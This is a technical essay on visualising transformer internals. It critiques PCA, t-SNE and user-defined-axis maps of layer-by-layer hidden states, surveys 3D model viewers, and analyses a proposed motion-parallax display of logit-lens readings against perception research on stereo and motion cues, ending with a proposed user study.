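Fernando and Guitchounts treat the residual stream as a dynamical system, a state that changes step by step, with layers in place of time. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded the state at the last token twice in each of the 32 layers, before attention and before the MLP. Each passage gave 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers. They fitted one PCA to all 64,000 vectors and kept two coordinates. With a separate PCA for each layer, the axes would differ between layers, and a line from one layer's point to the next would not be meaningful.

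The passages followed similar curved paths. Early layers spread their variance over more directions than later ones, so a two-axis map leaves out more of what distinguishes the early states.

A few long vectors can also dominate such a map. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found that states get longer with depth in GPT-2 and LLaMA 7B, and that the first token's state is far longer than the rest in the middle layers. Before mapping the layers, they scaled all states to length 1 and left out the first token. Scaling loses little information about what the output step would produce from a state, since RMSNorm also discards the length. Their maps show a clear progression from layer to layer, but each point is an average over many texts or positions rather than one token's state.

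Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, also fitted one PCA to all layers together. In three Llama models, the states at the last token of each question formed smooth curves in order of depth. The team estimated that the states occupy a space of about three dimensions (2.98) and therefore kept three components. This kind of estimate doesn't determine how many straight axes a map needs; a helix, for example, is a one-dimensional curve but takes three axes to draw. Ning and colleagues found that the pattern GPT-2 uses to encode token positions is still visible in every pairing of the first six components.

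A smooth curve is also weaker evidence of an organised computation than it seems. Each layer adds to a running sum, so the hidden states of neighbouring layers are mostly the same and their points usually lie close together. PCA also makes a long random walk look smooth. In a space with very many dimensions, the first principal component of such a walk captures about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, and the points lie along a parabola. To show that a path is unusual, researchers need to compare it with random steps or measure something other than its appearance.

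### What a projection leaves out

Two distant states can land on the same point. Suppose a model has a width of three and a researcher fits PCA to these six states, whose average is zero:

| State | Place on the map |
|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| (−10, 0, 0) | (−10, 0) |
| (0, 8, 0) | (0, 8) |
| (0, −8, 0) | (0, −8) |
| (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0, −5) | (0, 0) |

The states vary most along the first dimension and least along the third, so a map with two axes drops the third. The map keeps 87% of the variance, but it puts the last two states, which are 10 units apart, at the same point. If the rows of W_U are (0, 0, 1) for "Paris" and (0, 0, −1) for "London", the first of these states gives "Paris" a probability above 0.999, and the second gives "London" the same probability. A map may omit the direction that determines the model's answer because the states vary too little along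 it across texts.

The shape of a path can mislead too. On the same map, a path through (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5), (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 5) appears as a straight line of length 3. Its true length is 15.3, and it turns by 157 degrees at each of the two middle points.

For this reason, *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) measures paths in the full space and uses projections only for pictures. The turning angle at layer l is the angle between two successive steps, h_l − h_(l−1) and h_(l+1) − h_l. In GPT-2 and two other small models, the average angle was 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning and analogy prompts and 15 to 18 degrees for small changes of wording. Steps in random directions would turn by about 90 degrees in a space this large, so the measured angles show, as a flat picture could not, that these paths are much straighter than a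 random walk.

Their conclusion that curvature reflects the complexity of the task is less secure. For prompts of several tokens, they average the states over all positions, including the first. According to Ning and colleagues, the first token's state becomes very long after a few layers and shrinks again near the end, so in a short prompt it could shape much of the path. The wording set includes changes such as "cat" to "a cat", so prompt length may account for part of the difference. The paper includes controls with random category labels, untrained weights, shuffled layers and other projections, but none for prompt length.

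Even an exact record of the steps doesn't determine the states. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) makes the same movements as one from (5, 5) to (6, 5) to (6, 6), although every state is different. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) makes the point that in real models, too, the motion from layer to layer doesn't determine the computation, so its method also uses the states' locations at selected depths.

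Fernando and Guitchounts tried an intervention on their map. They chose a grid of points, typically ten by ten, and converted each one back into a full state:

h_new = μ + x v₁ + y v₂

They then inserted this state at a chosen layer and followed its path through the next 12 sub-layers. If the path returned to its usual course, the later layers might be correcting the disturbance. In the full paper, the states recovered best after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, and poorly after changes at layers 0 and 31. In a shorter conference version, Fernando and Guitchounts report a pull towards the original states after changes at layers 0 and 7, but not at later layers, and call the result preliminary. The two versions differ on layer 0 and the later middle layers.

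Another problem with the test is that the new state has the average value in every direction except the two on the map, so it lacks whatever else distinguished that text. The paper acknowledges that such jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes. A path may also return to its usual place on the map without returning in the other 4,094 dimensions.

### Paths that depend on the projection method

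PCA guarantees that two states are at least as far apart as their points on the map, because dropping coordinates can only shorten a distance. t-SNE, a nonlinear method, gives up this guarantee to keep close neighbours together. It usually starts from a random arrangement and adjusts all the points jointly, so a second run or a different set of points can give a different map.

*Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, 2025), a viewer presented at the IEEE VIS conference, uses t-SNE because it preserved local structure better than PCA, which Singh and Mueller tried first. The user picks a word that GPT-2 has generated, then an earlier token that received a lot of attention. The viewer draws that token's path through the 12 layers, showing only the layers where its state changes most. Arcs show how strongly the token attended to others at a selected layer. The paths typically change little in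 the early layers, drift more in the middle layers and turn sharply in the final ones.

A comparison mode shows the path of the same earlier token for two different generated words. In one example, the paths of "of" diverge, which Singh and Mueller attribute to the model recomputing its hidden states as the text grows. But later tokens can't affect the states at "of", so if the preceding text is the same, these states should be identical in both cases, apart from rounding. The divergence most likely comes from the projection, which may have placed the same states differently in two runs. Singh and Mueller warn that t-SNE can distort space and that users should interpret distances and paths only qualitatively.

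The viewer can also label each point with the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the state. In the middle layers, these are mostly words such as "of" and "in". At the last layer they include "SPONSORED" and "Reviewer", and Singh and Mueller conclude that the final states have lost semantic clarity. Yet the model's output step turns the same states into sensible next words. GPT-2 ties its embedding and output weights, so these labels closely resemble the logit lens. But cosine similarity, unlike the logits, ignores the length of each token's embedding vector, which may be why such rare tokens rank highest.

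Repeating a projection helps distinguish stable patterns from accidents. Ning and colleagues ran UMAP, another nonlinear method with a random element, six times on LLaMA states. In three runs, a few outlying points squeezed the rest into a smaller area. But attention outputs and MLP outputs occupied separate regions every time, as they did under PCA, so that separation is probably real.

### Axes that the user defines

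Another difficulty with PCA is that its axes have no names and change with the data. Liu and colleagues found that the curves of different models can differ by a rotation, so the same coordinates don't necessarily mean the same thing in two models.

*Parallax* (Molino, Wang and Zhang, 2019) addresses both problems by letting users define the axes. The tool's plots are flat and don't shift with the viewpoint, so despite its name it doesn't use depth parallax. It displays fixed word embeddings, which have one vector per word whatever the context, not a transformer's hidden states.

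The user types a formula for each axis, and the program calculates a vector from it. Molino and colleagues explain in the tool's documentation that king − man + woman can serve as a single axis. A word's coordinate on an axis is its similarity to the axis's vector or its distance from it. In one of the paper's plots, the horizontal axis is king − man and the vertical axis is woman. "King" and "queen" lie furthest along the diagonal between the two axes. "Emperor" and "throne" are closer to the horizontal axis, and "mother" and "wife" are closer to the vertical one.

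Two axes can overlap, as "google" and "microsoft" do because their vectors are similar. A special operator removes the shared part:

a without b = a − ((a · b) / |b|²) b

For example, removing the direction of (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). When Molino and colleagues removed "microsoft" from "google" and "google" from "microsoft", words such as "advertisement" appeared near one end of the plot and names of operating systems near the other.

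Twelve data scientists and machine learning researchers compared this method with t-SNE. Given a pair of words, such as "banana" and "strawberry", they had to name five words that were related to both or that distinguished them. Two linguists supplied the correct answers. Participants were more accurate with the defined axes, even when that plot showed numbers instead of words and the t-SNE map still showed words. Nine of the twelve preferred the defined axes. However, the axes were the two words in the question, so the result applies to people who already know which concepts matter to them.

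The same idea could make layer paths readable. Instead of a principal component, each axis would be the row of W_U for a chosen token. In the earlier example of French-to-Chinese translation, the rows were (1, 0) for "flower" and (0.8, 0.6) for "花":

| State | Logits: flower, 花 | Cosine similarities: flower, 花 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, (3, 0) | 3, 2.4 | 1.00, 0.80 |
| Late layer, (3, 3) | 3, 4.2 | 0.71, 0.99 |

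With logits as coordinates, the path goes straight up and crosses the diagonal, where both words have the same score. A viewer can see which word leads and by how much, and that the score of "flower" hasn't changed. With cosine similarities, "flower" seems to fade, although no layer has reduced the state's component in that word's direction. Normalising the state would have the same effect. A display should therefore be labelled with the measure it uses.

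These axes mean the same thing for every prompt, unlike the axes of a PCA map refitted to each new set of texts. But they show only the concepts the user thought of, and different states with the same two scores still appear at the same point. They also have the logit lens's problem with representational drift. A designer could instead use the Jacobian lens's directions, which differ from layer to layer, but then the path might bend because the axes have changed, even if the hidden state stays the same.

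### Three-dimensional models of the architecture

In 2023 the software engineer Brendan Bycroft published an interactive three-dimensional model of a GPT-style network. It shows matrices as blocks of cells, one for each number. Blue cells are weights, which training has fixed, and green cells are values that the network computes from its input. The user can rotate the model, zoom in on a cell and step through the calculation, down to individual additions and multiplications.

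The animated network has about 85,000 parameters, and its task is to put six letters in alphabetical order, according to Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024). Given C, A, B, A, C, B, it should produce A, A, B, B, C, C. The display also includes models with the dimensions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but it doesn't load GPT-2's weights, which take up hundreds of megabytes, as Bycroft notes in *Brendan Bycroft's Home Page & Projects*. The larger models therefore show how many matrices there are, how big they are and how they connect, but no calculation, so they would look the same for any input text.

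Even for the small network, the display shows the procedure rather than what the network has learned. A viewer can check how a dot product combines a row of weights with a column of values without finding out why those weights sort letters. The display's developer has said that the project is a way to learn the algorithm and won't help much with understanding what each layer does.

*GPT-2's Attention Weights, Visualized* (Parhar, 2025) plots attention weights from a real language model, GPT-2 Small. Each of the model's 12 layers has its own three-dimensional plot, with the attention heads stacked vertically. The two horizontal axes are the token that attends and the token it attends to, and pointing at a cell shows its exact weight. Each layer has 12 heads, so the model produces 144 attention matrices for a prompt. For a 10-token prompt, these contain 7,920 weights after the mask removes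 attention to later tokens.

The token axes have a natural order, but the vertical axis, which stacks the heads, doesn't. Heads in a layer work in parallel, and head 3 is no more closely related to head 4 than to head 11. A pattern that seems to rise through the stack may therefore depend only on how the heads are numbered. Layers, by contrast, are numbered in the order the model computes them.

Some other three-dimensional displays don't use depth to represent the model's architecture. In VPanjeta's *LLM-MRI*, a set of viewers for GPT-2, the third axis of the token map is another projected coordinate. 09Catho's *AXON* draws sparse autoencoder features from one layer of GPT-2 and links those that are active at the same token. A layout program sets their positions, so a feature at the back doesn't come from a later layer.

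The table shows which of these displays contain the results of an actual run.

| Display | What position stands for | Values computed from an input |
|---|---|---|
| Bycroft, letter-sorting network | Place in the architecture | Yes |
| Bycroft, GPT-2 and GPT-3 sizes | Place in the architecture | No |
| Parhar | Attention heads and pairs of tokens | Yes |
| Timm | Tokens, layers and entries of the vector | Yes |
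| VPanjeta, token map | Three projected coordinates | Yes |
| 09Catho | Layout of a graph | Yes |

A three-dimensional display can combine the full architecture of a small language model with data from a real run. AInauten News' *Show HN* (2026) describes one for GPT-2 Small that shows activations and attention scores from an actual prompt. But a viewer can't tell from an activation of 1.7 or an attention weight of 0.4 which word a layer favours. To show that, the display would need a lens reading at each layer and token, as in the flat grids.

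## Separating layers by parallax

When a viewer moves sideways, near objects shift further across the view than distant ones, an effect called motion parallax. From a train, a fence beside the track sweeps past while a hill on the horizon hardly moves. A display of lens readings could use this effect to separate layers. Each layer would be a transparent plane showing its readings for successive tokens as a row of words, with the final layer in front and the earlier layers behind it. The planes would slide by different amounts as the user moved the pointer or their head.

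As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a prototype that uses parallax to separate lens readings by layer, and the origin of the idea is unclear. Existing lens viewers are flat, and the three-dimensional models of transformers don't include lens readings. The closest thing to a description is *transformer visualizations* (2025), a personal blog post with sketches by Anthropic's model Claude. Claude recommends stacking the layers and letting a camera move between them, but its sketches show the strength of activations rather than the words a layer favours. The case for parallax therefore rests on geometry and on experiments with other kinds of data.

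### How far each plane moves

Suppose a point lies X units to the right of the viewpoint and Z units away. With a focal length of f, it appears at fX/Z in the image. If the viewpoint moves c units to the right, the point appears at f(X − c)/Z, so it has shifted left by fc/Z. Let the front plane be at distance D, with a spacing of s between planes. Plane k then shifts by

shift = f c / (D + k s)

where k is 0 for the front plane. The table gives the shifts for a 48-layer model, such as the largest GPT-2, with f = D = 10, s = 0.5 and c = 1. One unit is 100 pixels on the screen, and the letters on the front plane are 20 pixels tall.

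| Plane, counted from the front | Distance | Shift | Extra shift compared with the plane behind | Letter height in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 1.000 | 0.048 | 20 |
| 12th | 15.5 | 0.645 | 0.020 | 12.9 |
| 24th | 21.5 | 0.465 | 0.011 | 9.3 |
| 36th | 27.5 | 0.364 | 0.006 | 7.3 |
| 48th | 33.5 | 0.299 | – | 6.0 |

Text shrinks in the same ratio as the shift, because both depend on f/(D + ks), so adding depth makes the text harder to read. Doubling the spacing to 1 would make the planes' movements differ more, but the letters on the last plane would be only 3.5 pixels tall. With a spacing of 0.1, they would be a comfortable 13.6 pixels tall, but moving the viewpoint by 100 pixels would separate the first two planes by only one pixel.

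The effect is also weakest at the back. In the table's example, the same movement separates the first two planes by 4.8 pixels and the last two by less than half a pixel. This may not matter much for the logit lens, since the earliest layers often give noise. It matters more in the middle layers, where neighbouring planes separate by only about one pixel, because many of the unspoken intermediate steps found with the Jacobian lens are there.

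A program can subtract the front plane's shift from all the others, so that the final layer stays still and the rest slide behind it. The twelfth plane then moves by 0.355 and the rearmost by 0.701, in the same direction as the viewpoint. A head-tracked display with its front plane at the surface of the screen gives the same result. The differences between the planes' shifts don't change, but the final prediction is easier to read because it no longer moves.

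### When the words overlap

The worst position for reading a token is directly in front of it. There X equals c, so f(X − c)/Z is zero for every plane, and all 48 readings lie on top of one another. The user has to look from the side or from above to separate them.

Looking from above works better, because words are wider than they are tall. For the words on two neighbouring planes not to overlap, the viewpoint must be above the row of words by at least

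letter height × (sum of the two planes' distances) / 2s

With letters 20 pixels tall, the viewpoint must be 410 pixels high to separate the first two planes and 1,330 to separate the last two. At 1,330 pixels, all 48 readings are separate, and the display is in effect a grid drawn in perspective. It takes up about 950 pixels of screen height, while a flat grid with 48 rows of 20-pixel letters needs 960. The stack therefore saves almost no space, although most of its letters are much smaller. Moving the planes closer together wouldn't help, because the viewpoint would have to go higher to separate them.

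Any advantage must therefore come from movement. As the planes slide, viewers might group the words that move together and so tell apart layers that overlap in every still image. Experiments would need to test whether people can read the words this way or only see that the words lie at different depths.

### Design choices for layered planes

Transparency also causes problems in a deep stack. If each plane lets through 90% of the light, the twelfth plane keeps 31% of its brightness and the forty-eighth keeps 0.7%. At 99%, the forty-eighth keeps 62%, but the planes are then almost invisible and can't show the background colours that flat grids use for probability or rank. Overlapping colours would also mix. A designer could leave the planes clear and colour the letters instead, but the words in front would still cover those behind.

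One remedy is to show fewer planes at once, for example by keeping the selected layer and two neighbours on each side fully visible and fading the rest. The user would then step through the model, much like scrolling through a grid. Another remedy is to let the user bring any layer to the front, since the most interesting readings are often not in the final layer.

A third option is to shift the planes according to the formula but keep all the letters the same size, much as some video games slide flat backgrounds at different speeds. This removes the conflict between depth and legibility. It also keeps the readings aligned for every token in the row when the viewpoint is at rest. However, size no longer indicates distance, and the words still overlap.

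Depth makes more sense if each plane holds more than one row. A lens gives a ranked list of candidates for every layer and token, so its results have three axes: layer, token and rank. A flat grid shows two of them and shows the third only after a click. Each layer could instead have its own plane, with tokens from left to right and the top ten candidates for each token from top to bottom. With ten tokens and 48 layers, the display would hold 4,800 words at once, so the overlap would be far worse.

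### Evidence from graphs

The best evidence for motion comes from graphs, which are nodes joined by lines. Ware and Franck (1996), in *Evaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Information Nets in Three Dimensions*, asked people whether a path of two lines connected two highlighted nodes. The computer placed the nodes at random in a virtual cube, and a path existed in half of the trials. In the flat condition, the program dropped the depth coordinate. Other conditions used glasses that gave each eye its own image (stereo), a picture that changed with the viewer's head position, or both.

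In the main comparison, eleven people judged graphs with between 21 and 291 nodes. Errors rose roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, so a single slope could describe the errors for each display.

| Display | Error rate at 100 nodes, from the fitted line | Size of graph with the same error rate, relative to flat |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 36.9% | 1.0 |
| Stereo | 23.2% | 1.6 |
| Head movement | 16.7% | 2.2 |
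| Head movement and stereo | 12.3% | 3.0 |

Another experiment with eleven people kept the graph at 75 nodes and compared different kinds of motion. Participants made errors in 26% of trials with the flat display. A motionless perspective picture was not significantly better, which counts against showing layers as a static three-dimensional stack. Stereo alone reduced errors to 15.4%, motion alone to an average of 11.4%, and the two together to 7.5%. Head movement, mouse control and automatic rotation gave similar results, so a parallax display might work with an ordinary pointer. However, participants took longer when they controlled the movement themselves, and several found the head-tracked stereo display somewhat stressful.

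A desktop screen might not have produced these results. *Holographic Parallax Improves 3D Perceptual Realism* (2024) describes the difference between the two eyes' images as the main depth cue within arm's reach, and motion parallax as the strongest from about a metre away. But a cue can give a strong impression of depth without being the most helpful for a task.

The flat condition was a weak baseline, though, because its nodes had random positions, whereas a program for drawing graphs on paper would have arranged them to reduce crossings. Ware and Franck also suggest that movement may help for a reason unrelated to depth, which is that lines that overlap in one image separate in the next. If so, moving the nodes of a flat drawing at random could work just as well. They call for further research on this.

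Later studies with better displays found larger gains. *Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions* used a very high-resolution stereo display, because earlier screens showed far less detail than the eye can resolve, and reports a much greater benefit than earlier studies. *Reevaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions* (Ware and Mitchell, 2005) reports an order-of-magnitude improvement over a flat display. According to *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (2025), a survey, Ware and Mitchell's observers reached 90% accuracy on graphs of 1,000 nodes with stereo and motion, but only on graphs of 33 nodes in two dimensions. Resolution would matter even more for layered text, because blur that leaves a node visible can make a word unreadable.

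The same survey reports that stereo helped people find groups of closely connected nodes in complex graphs, but that flat displays were faster for simple ones.

### Evidence from memory and scatterplots

Flat displays work better when people have to remember where things are. In 2002, Cockburn and McKenzie had people arrange images of web pages and find them again, both in physical models and in equivalent computer systems. Performance got worse in both as people were given more freedom to use depth, so poor graphics can't be the whole reason. Participants also found the versions with more depth more cluttered and less efficient.

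Tavanti and Lind found that people recalled the positions of letters better in a three-dimensional interface. Cockburn (2004), in *Revisiting 2D vs 3D Implications on Spatial Memory*, repeated the experiment with tighter controls and found that perspective made no difference. That result applies to still images without stereo, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from parallax.

Research on scatterplots offers little support for depth either. Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory (2013), in *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices*, compared flat plots, rotatable three-dimensional plots and grids of flat plots, one for each pair of axes. They reduced 75 datasets to a few dimensions with PCA, t-SNE and two other methods. Two trained coders judged how well 5,460 coloured groups of points stood apart in 816 displays. A flat plot was often good enough. When it wasn't, another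 reduction method usually helped more than a third dimension, and the rotatable plots often separated the groups less well. This was true even of artificial datasets designed to suit three dimensions.

The study used many datasets but only two judges, and it didn't measure the time people lose by rotating a plot. For that, Sedlmair and colleagues rely on earlier research, in which users of three-dimensional plots misjudged distances, became disoriented and had to navigate more. In one search task they review, flat plots did as well as or better than three-dimensional ones, even when the flat plots captured only 50–70% as much of the variation in the data.

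Depth is hard to judge in a point cloud because points have no surfaces whose shading could show it. A layered display has more structure, because every word lies on a reference plane shared with other words. *Surrounded by Friends* (2026), a study of networks in virtual reality, notes that people perceive depth better when nodes share such a plane than when they float freely. Users of a layered display should therefore at least find it easier to tell which words belong together.

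### Which tasks resemble reading layers

People use lens displays for several tasks, and the evidence on depth differs between them.

| Task | Closest experiment | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a word back to the earlier tokens that supplied it | Finding paths in graphs | Motion could help a lot |
| Following the readings at one token through the layers | Finding paths in graphs, but with the path already known | Little to gain |
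| Finding a cell again | Spatial memory | A flat grid is as good or better |
| Seeing which layers or tokens form groups | Judging groups in scatterplots | A flat grid is usually enough |
| Comparing values at two layers | Judging distances in scatterplots | A flat grid is better |

A grid puts all the readings for one token in the same column, so a reader can follow the token through the layers without parallax. A parallax display hides this arrangement and then uses movement to recover it. Following a token resembles the path tracing in Ware and Franck's study, but their participants had to work out which node a line led to.

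The links between tokens are better suited to parallax. Attention brings information from earlier positions at many layers, and viewers such as the LM Transparency Tool and MicroLens already estimate where it came from. In a flat drawing, these links cross each other and run over the words. If each layer had its own plane, the links would run through the space between planes, and moving the viewpoint would help the user see where each one ends. This is close to the task in which motion and stereo tripled the size of graph people could handle.

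The other argument for parallax is that it can show all the layers at once, although people would only see that the layers are there and couldn't read them. With 20-pixel letters, a flat grid of the 126 layers in the largest Llama 3.1 model would be 2,520 pixels tall, more than the 2,160 of a 4K screen, whereas a stack can fit them all in the area of one plane. Ware and Franck warn against assuming that a third dimension multiplies how much a display can show, because people see the surfaces of things and not the details inside a solid. A stack might still work as an overview of one pinned word, with bright letters wherever it ranks highly and faint ones elsewhere. But a flat heatmap of ranks shows the same pattern without hiding anything, and its cells can shrink to a few pixels because they don't need to contain words.

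Values are especially hard to compare across planes. A word at the back looks smaller and dimmer than the same word in front, so a reader may think it is less probable. If the program uses brightness to show probability, a strong reading on the thirtieth plane could look like a weak one on the third. Keeping the letters the same size and the planes fully transparent would solve this, but it would also remove two of the cues users rely on to judge a word's depth.

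### False distances between layers

A gap between two planes also looks like a measurement, so equal spacing makes each layer seem to change the hidden state by the same amount. In GPT-2, the reading changes far more at the first layer than at most later ones, so equal gaps would hide one of the logit lens's most striking results. A grid's rows are equally spaced too, but people are used to reading rows as a list, so the spacing looks less like a real distance.

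The gaps could instead be proportional to the change between neighbouring layers, but KL divergence can't supply them because, as *interpreting GPT* points out, it doesn't measure distance in any space. In the earlier two-token example, the input was (0.99, 0.01), the reading after the first layer was (0.5, 0.5) and the final output was (0.01, 0.99). With the later distribution as the first argument, the KL divergence is 2.33 bits from the input to the first layer and 0.92 bits from there to the output. Planes with these gaps would place the input and the output 3.25 bits apart, but the divergence computed directly between them is 6.50 bits, so no arrangement along a line can match all three numbers.

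Spacing the layers by the distance between successive hidden states doesn't solve the problem either, although this is a true distance. The path through the layers bends, so the steps add up to more than the direct distance between the first state and the last. Tokens also change by different amounts at the same layer, but a flat plane puts them all at one depth. The least misleading choice is probably to space the layers equally, number them, and show how much each layer changes the reading in a separate chart.

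### A test against the flat grid

A fair test would compare parallax with the usual flat grid, using the same readings in the same screen area. The grid should have all the features of good flat viewers, including scrolling and pinned words. Otherwise parallax might do better only because the grid was poor, which may also be why Ware and Franck's moving graphs did better than flat ones.

Two more versions would show where any benefit comes from. One would show the layered stack without movement. The other would move the planes by the same set of amounts, but assign those amounts without regard to depth. If this shuffled version worked as well as true parallax, the benefit would come from uncovering hidden words rather than from perceiving depth. That would address the question Ware and Franck left open.

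Participants would use all four versions, in varying order, with models of 12, 24 and 48 layers. They might have to:

- find the first layer at which a given word leads at a given token
- say which of two readings has the higher probability
- trace a word through two or more attention links to the token it came from
- return to a cell they visited a minute earlier
- say which of two pairs of neighbouring layers differs more

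The last task would measure false impressions of distance. The experimenter can calculate the answers to all five tasks from the data. The words should be unrelated to the prompts, since anyone who reads "The capital of France is" can guess "Paris" without looking at the display. Many short trials per person would also help, since the study of PatchLens could detect only large differences.

A test of parallax needs some control over the viewpoint. *Investigating Crossing Perception in 3D Graph Visualisation* (2025) restricted head movement because a new viewpoint can change what is being measured, and faded out the graph when a participant's head left the permitted area. In a parallax test, movement is part of the treatment, so the experimenter should record it and use the fade only to give everyone the same range of movement. The starting position matters too. *Show Me Your Best Side* (2025)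 collected the viewpoints that 23 people liked and disliked for 36 three-dimensional graph drawings, and notes that analysts mostly choose viewpoints ad hoc. Random starting positions would prevent one favourable angle from deciding the result.

Errors and times for each number of layers would then show how quickly each display gets harder to use as the model grows. Existing evidence suggests that the grid should work better for finding, comparing and returning to cells, and that parallax is most likely to outperform it for tracing links. If the results confirm this, a designer could keep the readings in a flat grid and open a layered view only when the user asks where a word came from.
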